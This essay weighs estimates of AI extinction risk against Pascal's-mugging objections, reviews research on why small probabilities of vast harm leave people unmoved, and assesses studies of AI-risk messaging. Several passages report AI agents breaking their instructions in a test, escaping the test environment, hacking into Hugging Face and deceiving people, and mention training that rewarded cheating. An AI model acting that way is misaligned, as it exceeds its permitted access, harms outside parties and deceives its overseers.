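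A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had a task and the means to carry it out. Thorstad himself notes that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke their instructions during a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such agents can easily explain why hacking is wrong. But Thorstad doubts that AI systems would go as far as trying to rule humanity, which is much more extreme than breaking into a company to do well on a test.

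If he persuaded you to lower the probabilities of the third and fourth claims from 70 per cent to 10 per cent each, and you kept the others the same, the total would fall from 12 per cent to 0.24 per cent, or about 1 in 400. But he argues only that the leading arguments don't establish what they need to. You could agree and still think that AI might seek power for some other reason, or that people might use it to cause a catastrophe.

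Critics also want to know how AI would kill people. GDN Online noted that Hubinger hadn't explained this. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that a very capable system might trick somebody into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, answered that laboratory work depends on getting the sequence, the temperature and the order of steps right, and that the attempt would more likely fail. His point lowers the odds that any one attempt would succeed. How much it lowers the total risk depends on the number of attempts and on how much better than people the system would be at such work.

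According to a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, the focus on extinction has distracted people from more plausible disasters. The essay discusses a 2025 study in which RAND, an American research institute, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, though such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. RAND did find it plausible that AI could wipe out humanity by secretly producing very potent greenhouse gases. The essay's objection is that an AI that could take over factories for this purpose could presumably also make more warheads. That is a fair criticism, but taking the nuclear route more seriously could also remove the inconsistency.

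Replacing extinction with a lesser catastrophe only slightly weakens the case for prevention. A 10 per cent chance of killing 800 million people means 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. But the change does affect what to spend money on. According to the essay, the "misaligned" behaviour in the well-known incidents came from training that rewarded cheating and from tests with the usual safeguards off, and how people could misuse AI deserves more attention. The Hugging Face agents were in a test, but they broke into a real company.

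### Unreliable is not the same as low

These criticisms are all reasons to distrust a figure of 10 per cent, but none of them shows that the true risk is small, because an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high.

Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave 1 per cent or less, half gave 10 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". But someone who gave every respondent equal weight would still have to take the average. Even if each of them had given the lowest answer that fits those figures, the average would be

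(0 + 1 + 10 + 25) / 4 = 9 per cent

To get down to 1 per cent, you would need a reason to trust the less worried researchers much more than the others.

There may be such a reason, because the respondents read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so their 1,500 answers amount to far fewer than 1,500 independent pieces of evidence. Karnofsky's adjustment also applies, because a rough estimate should move you only a little from what you would otherwise believe. Someone who starts from the fact that no technology has yet ended humanity will stay near zero, while someone who starts from the thought that people have never shared the planet with anything more intelligent than themselves may stay quite high. The survey does little to settle which starting point is better.

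Grace claims less for her survey results than many headline writers do. In the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, she says that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is more informative than the exact percentage. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to speed up or regulate a technology rests on an assumption about its danger. The survey does show that some people who work on AI are worried.

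### Does "even 1 per cent" bring the mugger back?

A common reply to sceptics is that their own estimate is high enough to justify action. One of Hanania's readers wrote that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for very similar policies. This can sound like the mugger's argument that Pascal should hand over his wallet whatever odds he gives.

We can test this by counting only the 8 billion people alive today. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion, about what Shulman and Thornley allotted to AI. At $5,000 a life, malaria charities could save 2 million people with that money if they could spend it all equally well. To match them, the programme would have to cut the risk of extinction by 2 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.025 percentage points.

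| Your credence in extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion | Share of the risk that the programme must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 800 million | 1 in 400 |
| 1 per cent | 80 million | 1 in 40 |
| 0.1 per cent | 8 million | 1 in 4 |
| 0.01 per cent | 800,000 | More than all of it |

Pascal's mugger can offset lower odds by promising a larger reward, but the number of people alive today is fixed. An argument based on saving them therefore weakens as the credence falls, and at a limit of $5,000 per life saved, it fails below 0.025 per cent. A rich government pays far more than that to save a life, so it would keep spending at lower odds, but at some point it should stop too.

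The size of the estimate matters more when the proposed sacrifice is much larger. Homeland Security Newswire objects that once extinction is on one side of the calculation, "almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable". Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. With 8 billion people facing a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the delay is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.75 per cent of that risk. At a 1 per cent risk, it must remove more than 7.5 per cent, and people could reasonably doubt that a year would achieve that. So estimates of 2 per cent and 17 per cent may both justify a research budget without both justifying a halt. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that an AI able to cure all diseases would also be more capable of killing us, so a low estimate of the danger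 may go with a low estimate of the benefits.

The mugging does return if the defender brings in future generations whenever the credence drops, because the stakes can then grow without any new evidence. It can also return if the 1 per cent is too high. Grace suspects that many of the 0 and 1 per cent answers in her surveys stand for tiny fractions of a per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million but says 1 per cent because it is the smallest number that comes to mind overstates the risk ten thousandfold. If Bostrom's Pascal had rounded his credence up to 1 per cent in the same way, he would have handed over his wallet for a promise of 101 happy days.

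Asking sceptics whether they think extinction from AI is more or less likely than the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning is a useful check before relying on their estimate of 1 per cent. If they say less likely, even the probability in the last row of the table is too high for them.

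## Why do small probabilities of vast harm leave most people unmoved?

Buying insurance is like paying to reduce existential risk, because in both cases you pay now to guard against a large loss that will probably never happen. In insurance experiments, some people ignore very unlikely losses and others pay far more for protection than it is worth. Their choices depend heavily on how the experimenter states the probability and how easily they can picture the harm.

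### Paying nothing or far too much

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, asked people to bid real money for insurance against losing $4, with the chance of loss ranging from 1 to 90 per cent. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1 per cent, where the expected loss was 4 cents. There, some people bid nothing and others bid much more than 4 cents, so few people bid close to the average.

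The experimenters then raised the loss to $40, kept its chance at 1 per cent and repeated the bidding for 50 rounds. The two groups' bids didn't converge with experience. If the rounds were independent, someone who never insured had about a 40 per cent chance of losing the $40 at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found the same split with large sums at stake and very small probabilities. When the probability was vague instead of exact, fewer people refused to pay, and the others offered more. Multiplying a vague probability by 1,000 made almost no difference to what people would pay, which depended much more on how worried they were. The risk from AI is also vague, so vagueness alone needn't make people ignore it. But because the experiment used only very small probabilities, it doesn't show that people would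 treat a 10 per cent risk like one of 0.01 per cent.

People may also prefer protection that is likely to pay out. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) describe a game from their earlier research in which players ran a farm and could insure it against five natural hazards. Each hazard had an expected loss of $495, and each policy cost $500.

| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Players who insured |
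|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | $247,500 | 33 per cent |
| 1 per cent | $49,500 | 45 per cent |
| 5 per cent | $9,900 | 52 per cent |
| 10 per cent | $4,950 | 49 per cent |
| 25 per cent | $1,980 | 73 per cent |

The loss in the first row would have taken a player's whole farm, yet two-thirds of the players didn't insure against it. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people regard insurance as an investment and like to get something back for their premium. Someone with that attitude would prefer malaria nets, which save lives every year, to a project that will probably make no visible difference. Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, reports that later studies found a somewhat smaller effect and didn't explain it convincingly.

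### One trip or 40,000

In the 1970s, few drivers in the United States wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. Slovic and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million trips ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. On every safe trip, drivers without belts avoid the bother of buckling up and suffer no harm, so they learn from experience to leave the belt off.

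The numbers look different over a lifetime. An American who makes 800 trips a year for 50 years makes 40,000 in all. The chances of at least one fatal accident and at least one disabling injury are then

1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.01

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.33

To see whether this would change people's minds, the researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper. They gave one group the probabilities for a single trip and the other the probabilities for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Only 4 of the 41 people in the single-trip group expected the information to change how often they wore a belt. In the lifetime group, 39 per cent expected to wear one more often. A law requiring belts or air bags had the support of 54 per cent of the single-trip group and 78 per cent of the lifetime group.

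The experiment has a serious flaw because the researchers also told the single-trip group that wearing a belt was "just not necessary" and the lifetime group that it was "quite important". Some of the difference may come from this advice rather than the numbers. They also asked only what people expected to do, and acknowledged that good intentions might not last through many more safe trips.

Still, the approach is easy to apply to AI. A 10 per cent risk over a century, spread evenly, is about 1 in 350,000 on any given day, which few people would worry about. Both figures describe the same danger, so a rule that ignores small probabilities can contradict itself by dismissing the daily risk but not the risk over the century. The figure for the century is more useful when a government is choosing a policy that will last for decades.

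Considering a longer period doesn't raise the odds for someone whose whole career has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, since they have only one career. Adding up the chances across many people can help instead. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, thinks one person may sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but a regulator shouldn't if 200 million people face it. If the risk is one of death, the expected toll is 400 deaths. Slovic and colleagues make much the same point about seat belts, and think drivers and safety officials are each partly right.

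### Telling small numbers apart

People also struggle to tell one small probability from another. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. According to Sunstein, people would pay the same average amount for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The average was also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

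Each person saw only one of these figures. Most people know that 1 in 100,000 is worse than 1 in a million, but either number on its own seems small. Psychologists call this a problem of evaluability. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge such numbers, including comparisons with other risks on the same scale.

Comparisons with other risks don't necessarily make people more worried. In the test that AI Impacts described, people who first read about risks such as lightning gave far lower estimates of the chance of extinction than usual. A speaker who offers such comparisons may therefore lead the audience to think the risk is smaller than the speaker does.

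Seeing several probabilities together doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sunstein cites a study in which over 40 per cent of respondents would pay the same to reduce a risk of death even when its probability varied widely. In another, people would pay only 20 per cent more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. V. Kerry Smith and William Desvousges even found that people would pay less for a larger reduction in the risk of death from hazardous waste.

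People do value eliminating a risk. Sunstein notes that they are much less enthusiastic about cutting a risk from 4 per cent to 3 per cent than from 1 per cent to zero, although each cut removes one percentage point. This is a problem for most work on existential risk, which might lower the danger from AI from 10 per cent to 9 but can't promise to eliminate it.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* that people tend to overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate how often common ones do. Someone could therefore overestimate a rare danger and still do nothing about it.

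### When the harm is vivid

Sunstein argues that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect. His clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people to imagine facing either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the median amount people would pay to avoid each.

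| Outcome | To avoid a 1 per cent chance | To avoid a 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| A $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The probability was 99 times as high in the last column. The payment rose eighteenfold for the penalty but by less than half for the shock.

Sunstein's own experiment supports the idea less clearly. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description of the cancer, the average rose from $71 for a risk of 1 in a million to $194 for 1 in 100,000, an increase of 173 per cent. With a gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241, an increase of 81 per cent. The difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant, and in dollars they were similar, at $123 and $108. The experiment does show that a tenfold increase in risk only roughly doubled what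 the students would pay.

Sunstein also describes research that compared radiation from nuclear waste, which makes people angry, with radiation from radon, which usually doesn't. When the risk was the same, people felt far more threatened by the waste. Their anger increased the sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in risk.

Standard theories don't predict that the weight people give a probability will change dramatically with the kind of harm or how someone describes it. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, people don't weight outcomes strictly by their probabilities. But Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that it gives no reason to expect such dramatic changes.

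Sunstein says that people's reaction to a harm, even the death of everyone on Earth, depends on whether they can picture it. People have familiar images of nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks. In a September blog post, *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) observes that most people know AI as something that makes life a little easier. He thinks we would reject a new kind of nuclear power if it had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and that only a serious accident involving AI might produce a similar reaction. He offers no data, but people do buy more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake and let it lapse as their memories fade.

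Slovic and colleagues, by contrast, think critics fear nuclear power because they believe a catastrophic accident is quite likely. They attribute this belief to the news, which reports breakdowns and ignores the days when nothing goes wrong. Good evidence that the probability is low should reassure people if Slovic and colleagues are right, but will do little if Sunstein is. Sunstein admits that in practice it is often hard to tell which explanation applies.

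The two also give different advice. Sunstein suggests that a government trying to raise concern about a real danger should draw attention to the worst case instead of the statistics. But lurid descriptions of car accidents had failed to make people wear seat belts, and Slovic and colleagues expected such appeals to keep failing unless they made an accident seem more likely. Perhaps drivers had seen too many safe trips for the descriptions to frighten them. Nobody has such experience with superintelligent AI, so vivid descriptions might work better there, though they would work just as well for a false alarm.

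### Is extinction much worse than losing most of humanity?

Arguments from astronomical stakes also assume that the end of humanity would be far worse than a disaster that killed most people. Parfit expected most people to disagree, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They then asked those who ranked the outcomes in that order whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

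The researchers also tried four other versions of the question. The table gives the percentage who saw the greater difference between 80 per cent and 100 per cent.

| Version of the question | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23 | 19 |
| The victims are zebras | 44 | 35 |
| The victims become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 |
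| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77 | 67 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the long-term consequences. They expected people to feel less strongly about dead zebras or sterile humans than about dead humans, and so to give more weight to the loss of the species. The sterility result didn't clearly replicate, since the difference between the sterility and unprompted versions narrowly missed statistical significance in the US sample.

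Anyone who counts only immediate deaths has answered correctly. With 8 billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and the second only 1.6 billion more. A reminder about the future roughly doubled the number of people who saw extinction as uniquely bad, so some had probably overlooked the future. But half of the British respondents and most of the Americans still disagreed after the reminder. Some may doubt that the future will be good, and others may think people who will never exist have lost nothing.

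People who devote themselves to existential risk see extinction differently from most people. Of 28 respondents who named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 thought extinction uniquely bad without being prompted. A speaker from this group may therefore leave out the explanation most listeners need of why extinction is uniquely bad.

Most people can care about extinction without accepting that step. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, 78 per cent called extinction bad, and respondents rated the need to prevent it at 6 out of 7 on average.

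### How likely would extinction have to be?

Insensitivity to the number of victims is called scope insensitivity. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tested it with 1,000 Americans. They asked how likely extinction this century would have to be to make preventing it society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 per cent. Another group first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million, and their median for extinction was 9.5 per cent.

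Thinking about the city halved the answer, to a median of 9.5 per cent, but that is still far too high for anyone who ranks risks by expected deaths. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as the disaster in the city. Even if such a person would prioritise the city only when its destruction was certain, they should give extinction the same priority at a probability of 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 per cent, which is 760 times lower than the median answer.

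Few people in these studies dismissed human extinction as a remote possibility. In a 2022 survey of 185 Americans, the median estimate of its probability within a century was 5 per cent, and 92 per cent of respondents thought that humanity could do something to reduce it. But the median probability they required before making extinction the highest priority was 30 per cent. In a Chinese sample, the median estimate was 15 per cent and the median threshold was 40 per cent.

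Whether people seem unmoved also depends on what you ask them. Of the same 185 Americans, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Yet 71 per cent said the probability of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate to justify that priority, so at least a third of the sample contradicted themselves. People also seem less ready to put extinction first when they have to give something up for it. When Coleman and colleagues asked another sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

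### Good reasons to be unmoved

Sound reasoning can also lead people to ignore a small risk of disaster. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) argue that even someone who maximises expected utility may fail to insure against a rare disaster, because finding out its true probability takes time and effort. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 20 chance that a flood policy is worth $500 more to you than it costs, and you can only find out by checking. Checking is then worth $25 to you, so if you would pay $100 to avoid the work, it isn't worth doing.

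Checking a claim about AI is much harder, because a listener could spend months reading and still find that experts disagree by a factor of ten or more. Even a listener who settled the question could do little alone about the answer, so an individual has less reason to investigate than a government that can pay others to do it. Kunreuther and Pauly note that insurers and regulators can help people overcome this obstacle, and an independent body that assessed the risk from AI could do the same.

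Listeners also have reason to discount very large stakes, because a speaker can always raise them by citing a higher estimate of future lives. Honest and dishonest speakers can do this equally easily, so a larger number is not evidence that the speaker is right.

Describing a greater harm may even make a warning less persuasive. Slovic and colleagues quote the psychologist Kenneth Higbee, who reviewed fifteen years of research on frightening messages and suggested that people may judge worse consequences less likely. Someone told that failing to brush their teeth could make them blind may worry less than someone told it could cause cavities. Higbee was explaining why frightening messages fail, but the listener is right to worry less about blindness, since cavities are far more common. People who doubt a claim more as its stakes rise may be using the same rule, much as Karnofsky recommends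 for rough estimates. The rule misleads them only when there is good evidence for the larger claim.

Accepting one claim of this kind also makes it hard to refuse the next. Slovic and colleagues point out that people can worry about only so many things, and must ignore many hazards, such as falling elevators and bursting dams, to get on with their lives. Giving 1 per cent of your income to each of 200 causes said to have astronomical stakes would take twice what you earn. You would need some way to choose among them other than the size of the stakes, which they all have in common.

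Refusing every such claim is an easy way to protect yourself, but you will also ignore true warnings. These reasons are much weaker against an argument that counts only people alive today, since their number is fixed.

### What a better argument could change

How to improve an argument depends on why listeners reject it.

| Why people are unmoved | What is likely to fail | What might work |
|---|---|---|
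| They treat a small probability as zero | The risk on a single day or to one person | The risk over a century or to a whole population |
| They can't judge small numbers | "One in a million" on its own | Comparisons with familiar risks |
| They can't picture the harm | Statistics | A concrete account of what could happen |
| They overlook the long-term future | Assuming that they have already considered it | Asking them to consider it, or arguing from people alive today |
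| They can't check the claim | A confident speaker | An assessment by an independent body |
| They suspect that the speaker has inflated the stakes | Larger stakes | Stakes that anyone can verify |
| They would have to accept many similar claims | Another appeal to the size of the stakes | Evidence that sets this danger apart from the others |

These explanations predict different reactions if a speaker replaces 8 billion lives with Bostrom's 10⁵². A listener who is insensitive to scope won't react to the larger number, and a suspicious listener will be less persuaded than before. Only someone who already multiplies stakes by probabilities should find the argument stronger.

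Mentioning the long-term future may change the mind of a listener who has never thought about it. But better wording can't supply missing evidence, make someone care more about extinction than about healthcare, or persuade a listener who doubts that anyone knows how to make AI safe.

Teaching people to calculate expected value doesn't seem to help much either. Coleman and colleagues gave some of 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in it, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Of those trained, 85 per cent then solved at least two of three practice problems. The experimenters told them to apply the method to extinction, but the trained participants gave extinction no higher priority than the untrained ones did.

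The trained group may have been unable to transfer what they had learned, or their priorities may already have been fixed. The training did lower their estimates of the risk. The median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 12 per cent among people without the training and 5 per cent among those with it. As a result, 77 per cent of the trained group thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority by their own standard, compared with 61 per cent of the others.

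## What moves people when messages about AI risk are tested?

Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. A campaigner who wants more done about the risk therefore has to choose between raising people's estimates of it and getting those who already believe in it to act. Researchers have tested both approaches, though some of the studies were very small.

### What people already believe

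In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, and that 63 per cent thought AI was likely to advance beyond human control. In the same survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

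Many people expect AI to destroy them and still use it, which SmarterArticles treats as a puzzle. But one person who gives up a chatbot has almost no chance of changing the outcome, so someone could fear AI, vote for regulation and still ask it to draft an email without contradicting themselves.

More polls followed in the weeks after Coxon resigned and Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10 per cent. The table adds figures from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

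| Pollster | Date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | 30 September 2026 | They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post | October 2026 | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

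The last two figures probably differ so much because people can be concerned about a threat without calling it a high risk. Public First's 63 per cent is also less alarming than it looks, because it includes the 26 per cent who chose "moderate". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the full 63 per cent as about two-thirds of respondents warning of moderate risk, but 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Together, those two groups make up 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent who told Ipsos that the risk was high.

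All these questions describe the risk in words. A respondent who calls it moderate may mean 1 per cent or 40 per cent, so we can't tell from the polls how many people hold an estimate like Hubinger's. We also can't tell whether the September warnings changed anyone's mind, because the later pollsters didn't repeat YouGov's question.

Extinction also worried people less than the other dangers Ipsos asked about. Thirty-three per cent saw a high risk of extinction, while 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 per cent of it eliminating many jobs and 54 per cent of it increasing inequality. Forty per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans.

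Far more people want some action than see a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In Public First's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that very few people want to stop AI completely. They would rather slow it down, because most think the United States has to develop it faster than China and many hope for medical discoveries. A campaigner for safety standards therefore doesn't need to convince most people that extinction is likely, though someone asking for a complete halt might need to.

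### One short argument

In 2024, AI Impacts tested whether reading a short argument changes people's estimates of AI risk. Its report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes four polls of about 570 Americans in all, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave their estimate again.

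Before reading anything, people's estimates had a mean of 24 per cent and a median of 11 per cent. After reading, 20 per cent of people in the main poll raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

Even that small rise may not reflect the arguments. One of the eleven was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but told readers only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. The dummy raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Only about 45 of the 500 people read each argument, so chance could easily change the ranking. People who answered with a slider also changed their answers more often, in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

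Counterarguments had a much larger effect. In the first poll, AI Impacts printed some under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change theirs. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. This is weak evidence because it compares separate polls, one with just 40 people. But news coverage of AI risk usually includes sceptics, so a test that leaves them out probably makes an argument look more persuasive than it would be in public.

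In AI Impacts' test of arguments about AI risk, the most successful ones described ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for example through catastrophic tools or the speed of change. Arguments that AI would be like a second intelligent species, or would pursue its own goals, did somewhat less well. An appeal to expert opinion did worst, although people who warn about AI often rely on such appeals. AI Impacts describes the test as "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors.

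### An hour with a persuasive speaker

Attendees at the Harvard talk in March 2026 heard a much longer argument. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

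Of the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* divides the audience by how much they said they already knew about the subject. (The table omits one person who had heard nothing about it.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in percentage points |
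|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who already knew the arguments moved less, perhaps because they had less to learn. Their starting estimates were no higher than the newcomers', so they had as much room to move up. The paper suggests that experts were better placed to judge the counterarguments, but only two of the ten changed their answers, which is far too few to show a pattern.

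The newcomers' shift is larger than anything AI Impacts found, for several possible reasons. A speaker has more time to answer doubts in an hour than in a paragraph. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they may have felt they ought to give a higher answer afterwards. Respondents also chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, so a slight change of mind could count as a rise of 20 points.

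About 180 people came, and 40 of those who completed the first survey didn't complete the second. If many of them were unimpressed and left, the average shift for the whole audience would be smaller. The study had no comparison group. The speaker and the moderator wrote it, so at least one of them had an interest in the result.

Newcomers also grew more confident, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, after an hour of listening mostly to one side. Their answers show that Soares was persuasive, but not that their new estimates were more accurate than their old ones.

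Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise. It reached 96 per cent afterwards, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages might lead people to sign a petition or contact their representative. The lead researcher works for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion about AI. In October 2025 the team showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. There were three messages for each theme.

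The method was maximum difference scaling. On each of 15 screens, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. They saw each message about three times on average. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling.

Of the six themes, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. In the paper's results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups and came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the abstract it did worst in every group.

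This ranking shows that these respondents found messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction. But a ranking always puts something last, even if every message works, so it doesn't show whether a message about extinction is better than no message. It also doesn't show whether anyone would sign a petition after reading either kind. The study scores messages by theme and by tactic, such as stating a risk or telling a story, but not by the stated probability of harm, so we can't infer from it whether "a 10 per cent chance of extinction" would do better than "a small chance".

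Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and take little interest in dangers they have never experienced. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI risk. One of their results counts against the first explanation, since messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death but did better than messages about inequality, mental health or existential risk. Perhaps people can picture a bomb or a plague more easily than a takeover by AI.

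They also suggest that a message as stark as the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may make listeners defensive. But at Harvard, none of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject lowered their estimate of the risk after an hour-long event about that book. However, people who buy a ticket to hear bad news may be less defensive than people who come across it in an online survey, and people who raise their estimate aren't necessarily ready to act.

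Extinction also came last in a later British experiment, a randomised trial run in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, which researches social movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the EA Forum, describes the trial.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a study in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI, and researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of all the harms. Social Change Lab had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted for about 1,600 participants in its message experiments, so the British sample alone was more than twice the planned total.

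The two studies used different methods in different countries, so their agreement lends the findings some support. But both rely on what people say would move them. According to the forum post, PauseAI, which campaigns about extinction, drew only about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. The low turnout fits the studies' results, but it could have many other causes, such as a small organisation.

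Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with jobs and children. Public pressure over these could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm, which might also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that the campaign could win only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots, that would do nothing to prevent extinction. People in their focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the most popular theme may not produce much political pressure.

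*Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by someone who works in climate communications, notes that the Seismic study is a single report arguing for one strategy. The post estimates that even well-targeted messages would shift opinion by only a few percentage points, or somewhat more than ten at best.

### Company leaders or the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, which are focus groups where participants turn a dial to show their reaction while they listen. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the firm changed its script between the rounds.

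In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Participants in both groups supported six proposed policies, including government safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

In the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment, hacked into Hugging Face and deceived people along the way. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

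The summary gives no scores or sample sizes, so it doesn't show how large the effect was. Engagious also revised the script to acknowledge that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could differences between the people in the two rounds.

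Still, the Hugging Face incident might persuade people whom the executives couldn't, because it happened to a real company and a sceptic can look it up. Accepting a warning from Altman means trusting someone who sells the product he is warning about. Bostrom's Pascal similarly had only the mugger's word for the Seventh Dimension.

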